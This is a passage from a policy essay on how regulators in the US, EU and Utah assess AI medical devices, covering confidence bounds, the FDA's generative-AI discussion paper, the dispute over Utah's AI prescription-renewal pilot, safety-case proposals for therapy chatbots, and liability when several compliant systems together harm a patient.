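The FDA sometimes writes a confidence bound into its regulations. One regulation covers glucose monitors designed to work with other companies' insulin pumps. More than 85 per cent of a monitor's readings below 70 mg/dL must be within 15 mg/dL of a blood test. The manufacturer has to show this with a lower 95 per cent confidence bound, not just the observed rate. If the readings were independent, 90 accurate readings out of 100 would fail, but 180 out of 200 would pass because the larger sample gives a tighter bound. Utah's thresholds for Legion use only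 the observed rate.

In the European Union, a medical device's risks must be acceptable when weighed against its benefits, and the manufacturer must support this with a clinical evaluation. For most devices above the lowest risk class, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the evidence. For AI devices that need this check, the EU's AI Act also requires manufacturers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance, but it does not specify values for the thresholds.

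Manufacturers of medical devices do not yet have to meet those duties, which were due to apply to them from 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments have since backed a new date of 2 August 2028.

Utah negotiates separately with each company over what evidence the company will provide, mainly agreement rates, monthly reports and physicians' reviews. The state's promise not to enforce some licensing rules doesn't bind anyone else, so an injured patient can still sue the company.

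### The FDA's proposals for generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. On its page for the paper, the agency describes it as neither guidance nor a change of policy, and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. The law firm Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could take months or years.

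Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the agency thinks the range of possible inputs and outputs of generative AI devices may be too large for the usual testing, a problem that also affects proofs about chatbots. The FDA is therefore considering a "competency-based" approach modelled on how doctors qualify. Doctors take exams, practise under supervision and face further checks during their careers, without being tested on every possible patient.

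Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, describes the proposed stages:

1. Benchmarking tests the device on standard cases without patients. It covers ten areas, including recognising emergencies, calculating doses, admitting uncertainty and performing equally well for different groups.
2. Clinical confirmation checks it in more realistic settings. The options range from past patient data to a prospective trial. One of them is shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside normal care but its answers don't affect patients.
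3. Monitoring continues after the device goes on sale. Clinicians could review samples of its work, and the manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks.

The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Benchmarks would also penalise unnecessary escalation, so a system couldn't pass by sending every patient to hospital.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this exchange. It argues that a trial measures one version of a product at one time, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. It also argues that expensive trials can bankrupt a company before it sells anything.

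Both points are fair, but patients bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. Suppose a device makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 1 per cent wrong, and clinicians review ten a day at random. They need 299 reviews, or about 30 days, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error. By then the device has made about 300 wrong decisions. In shadow deployment, the same 299 reviews would not have exposed any patient to those errors.

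Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is sceptical for other reasons. Lenz says benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, which manufacturers already do. The FDA has suggested a similar trade for other devices, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to make one. Lenz also points out that the paper doesn't explain how a manufacturer should write the requirements that determine the pass marks. This is the most serious omission for a mathematical guarantee, because errors can't be counted unless a specification defines them.

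In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asks for tests of specific tasks instead of general "competency". That would also help a guarantee, since it is easier to define a countable error for "recognises when to escalate" than for "is competent". The Chamber also opposes treating a device as riskier simply because patients use it, which the FDA is considering because patients may be less able to spot a wrong answer.

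*GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments in total. Some of the disagreement is about who should be in charge. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, since states normally license doctors.

The FDA has little experience with such products. A government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. Innolitics disputes that there are none, citing a system from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. It describes the system as a conversational AI built around a fixed protocol and supervised by a clinician. If that is right, the protocol would be the part best suited to a proof.

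The FDA is already testing a lighter approach in a pilot called TEMPO, which it runs with a Medicare programme for chronic disease. It intends not to enforce requirements such as premarket authorisation for selected devices while they are used in that programme. The FDA says one aim of the pilot is to collect real-world evidence.

*4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that the companies that had joined by 21 August include Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides therapy for depression and anxiety, and Cadence, whose software helps clinicians adjust blood-pressure drugs. The FDA expects to admit up to about ten manufacturers in each clinical area, but it has not specified how much evidence a company needs to join, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO*.

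### The dispute over Utah's pilot

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. They wrote that the state had told them about the pilot only after it went live. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient for every refill, and that patients who keep renewing without reassessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

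The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role is only advisory. It also objected that the members should have agreed on their recommendation in a public meeting. It offered to share data from the pilot and to involve the board in reviewing future proposals.

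The physicians' review was a good reason not to stop the pilot in April, but it does not justify the later phases, in which prescriptions would no longer wait for that review.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, is mainly concerned about those phases. In a letter of 25 June, it urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair. It argued that the AI's agreement with physicians does not by itself establish safety, and that the evaluation should also check for missed problems, medication errors and unequal effects on different groups.

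A better guarantee could meet some of these objections but not others.

| Objection | Who raised it | Could a better guarantee meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with physicians doesn't establish safety. | College | Largely, if independent reviewers also measure how many errors physicians miss. |
| Some groups of patients may fare worse. | College | Yes, for groups named in advance, if each has enough cases. |
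| Patients may stay on outdated treatment. | Board | Partly. A monitor can block renewals when the last visit to a physician was too long ago, but can't judge whether that visit was thorough. |
| A refill request is a chance to notice that an illness is getting worse. | College | Only with a different kind of study, one that compares patients' health with and without AI renewals. |
| The state didn't consult the board before launch. | Board | No. This is a complaint about procedure. |
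| AI should complement physicians' judgement, not replace it. | College | No. It would apply even to a system that never made a mistake. |
| It is unclear who is responsible for harm. | College | No. Legislators, courts or contracts have to settle this. |

The College doesn't give an acceptable error rate, so no company can tell in advance what sample size or confidence bound would satisfy it. Utah's requirement of "consistent safety" has the same problem. A specified rate would separate the dispute about evidence from the one about replacing physicians, though it would not end the latter.

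### Alignment plausibility

A proposal from July 2026 takes a different approach to assurance. Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment Plausibility*, start from mental health chatbots. They argue that a developer should give a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system can be trusted. The argument has three parts, based on how society supervises clinicians:

- The developer states the system's values in enough detail to guide clinical behaviour, for example that it should gently challenge a distorted belief instead of agreeing with it.
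- The training instils those values, and the developer measures whether it has worked.
- Oversight after release detects changes in behaviour and slow harms, and leads to corrections.

The name comes from biological plausibility, the argument that a treatment works through a known mechanism in the body. The format comes from safety cases, which break a safety claim into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. Regulators have accepted such arguments before. In 2014 the FDA recommended a safety assurance case for infusion pumps.

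A developer making a safety case for AI usually argues that the system is incapable of harm, that outside controls prevent harm, or that the system can be trusted despite being capable of it. Williams and colleagues think only the third argument will work for therapy chatbots. These systems are clearly capable of harmful replies, and a filter that checks one message at a time can't detect a user's growing dependence over several months.

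Guarantees about single decisions have a weakness, because the error rate per message could be zero while the relationship as a whole makes the patient worse. Statistics can still address the problem, but someone first has to choose an outcome to measure, such as the share of users who withdraw from friends within six months. A trial can then produce a confidence bound on that outcome.

Alignment plausibility is too weak to replace numerical bounds. It supplies neither the exact rule R nor the failure probability δ in the first section's template. Two prescribing systems could have the same stated values, training method and oversight, yet one could make ten times as many errors as the other. Good values also don't imply competence, since a system that puts the patient's wellbeing first can still misread 5 mg as 50 mg.

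Flecainide, the heart drug that Utah removed from Doctronic's list, shows the danger of relying on plausible reasoning in medicine. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with sudden death, and flecainide suppresses them, so doctors expected it to save lives. In a trial published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients who took flecainide or a similar drug died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

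Williams and colleagues require evidence, both before and after release, that the system follows its values in practice, but they don't prescribe any metrics. Regulators might set minimum expectations, while the developer would choose the measures and justify them. Developers may then choose measures on which their products do well. Under the certificate that Levy and Perl propose, by contrast, a public authority sets the acceptable failure rate before testing begins.

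Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the science of measuring alignment is immature. They see this as a reason to adopt the standard now, because developers would then have to build the missing methods. That is reasonable if regulators use the standard alongside bounds. A sample of tests can't establish by itself that a system will behave the same way in new situations, but a good account of how the system was trained could support that assumption.

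### One product at a time

Williams and colleagues apply their standard to one product for a defined health use. Regulators work in the same way. Under the FDA's proposal, the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device that people use. The developer of an underlying AI model could file confidential information about it with the agency, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that this would not authorise the model for any use. In Utah, each company has its own agreement and formulary.

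This makes sense for the performance of a single product, since the same model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another. But it leaves no one responsible for rules that apply to several systems jointly. No FDA, EU or Utah rule appears to require any authority to assess the combined effect of separately approved systems on the same patient. The ten areas in the FDA's proposed benchmarks include knowledge of drug interactions, but none covers an order that another company's system is about to send.

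Regulators do assess combinations that a manufacturer intends. Under EU device law, if a manufacturer designs a device for use with others, the whole combination must be safe. Under the FDA's rules for diabetes devices, a patient can combine one company's glucose monitor with another's pump and a third's dosing software, and the agency doesn't have to review every combination. Each part has to meet published requirements, such as the accuracy bound for glucose monitors, so the rules work much like the contracts in the previous section.

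Two prescribing services that share a patient by chance are not an intended combination. Drug labels cover part of the problem. For example, SSRI labels warn about bleeding when patients also take NSAIDs, but the warning helps only if the prescriber knows the patient is taking the other drug.

Utah is in a good position to fill the gap. One office signs all of its agreements and can change or cancel them, so it could give each service a share of the dose limit or require them all to use a common checkpoint. The FDA would find this harder, because many of the services and clinicians may be outside its authority.

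People disagree about who should monitor even a single device's performance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has asked how to divide monitoring between manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others. MedTech Dive reported that in an earlier FDA consultation on AI devices, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies opposed new requirements. None of these groups is an obvious choice to look for harm that appears only when two products interact.

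### Who is liable when every system complied?

Suppose the patient with two acetaminophen renewals suffers liver damage, although both services followed their agreements. Following the rules usually doesn't protect a company from a negligence claim in the United States, because a court can decide that a reasonable company would have done more. The patient could argue that each service should have asked about recent orders from other services, which would take almost no effort. That argument gets stronger as more services open, because an overlap becomes easier to foresee.

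The patient could still have difficulty recovering damages. Under Utah law, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. Suppose the damage comes to $100,000 and a jury assigns 30 per cent of the fault to each of the two companies and 40 per cent to the patient, who took both prescriptions. Each company owes $30,000. If one is bankrupt, the patient loses that company's $30,000. If the jury finds that both companies acted reasonably, the patient gets nothing.

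A new European product liability directive will strengthen patients' position for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and doesn't require the patient to prove negligence. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can claim full compensation from either, although a court may reduce the amount if the patient was partly at fault.

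Contracts between services would make responsibility easier to trace. If the promises together imply the 4 g limit, a patient can exceed it only when a service broke its promise or a listed assumption was false. If every promise and assumption held and the total was still 5.2 g, the promises were inadequate, and whoever approved them is at fault. In Utah that could be the state, but state law generally protects it from lawsuits over approvals it grants.

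A fund that pays without proof of fault would avoid the problem. The United States has had such a fund for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, financed by a tax on each dose. Utah could require a similar contribution for each renewal in its agreements, so that a patient injured by two compliant systems wouldn't have to prove which was to blame.
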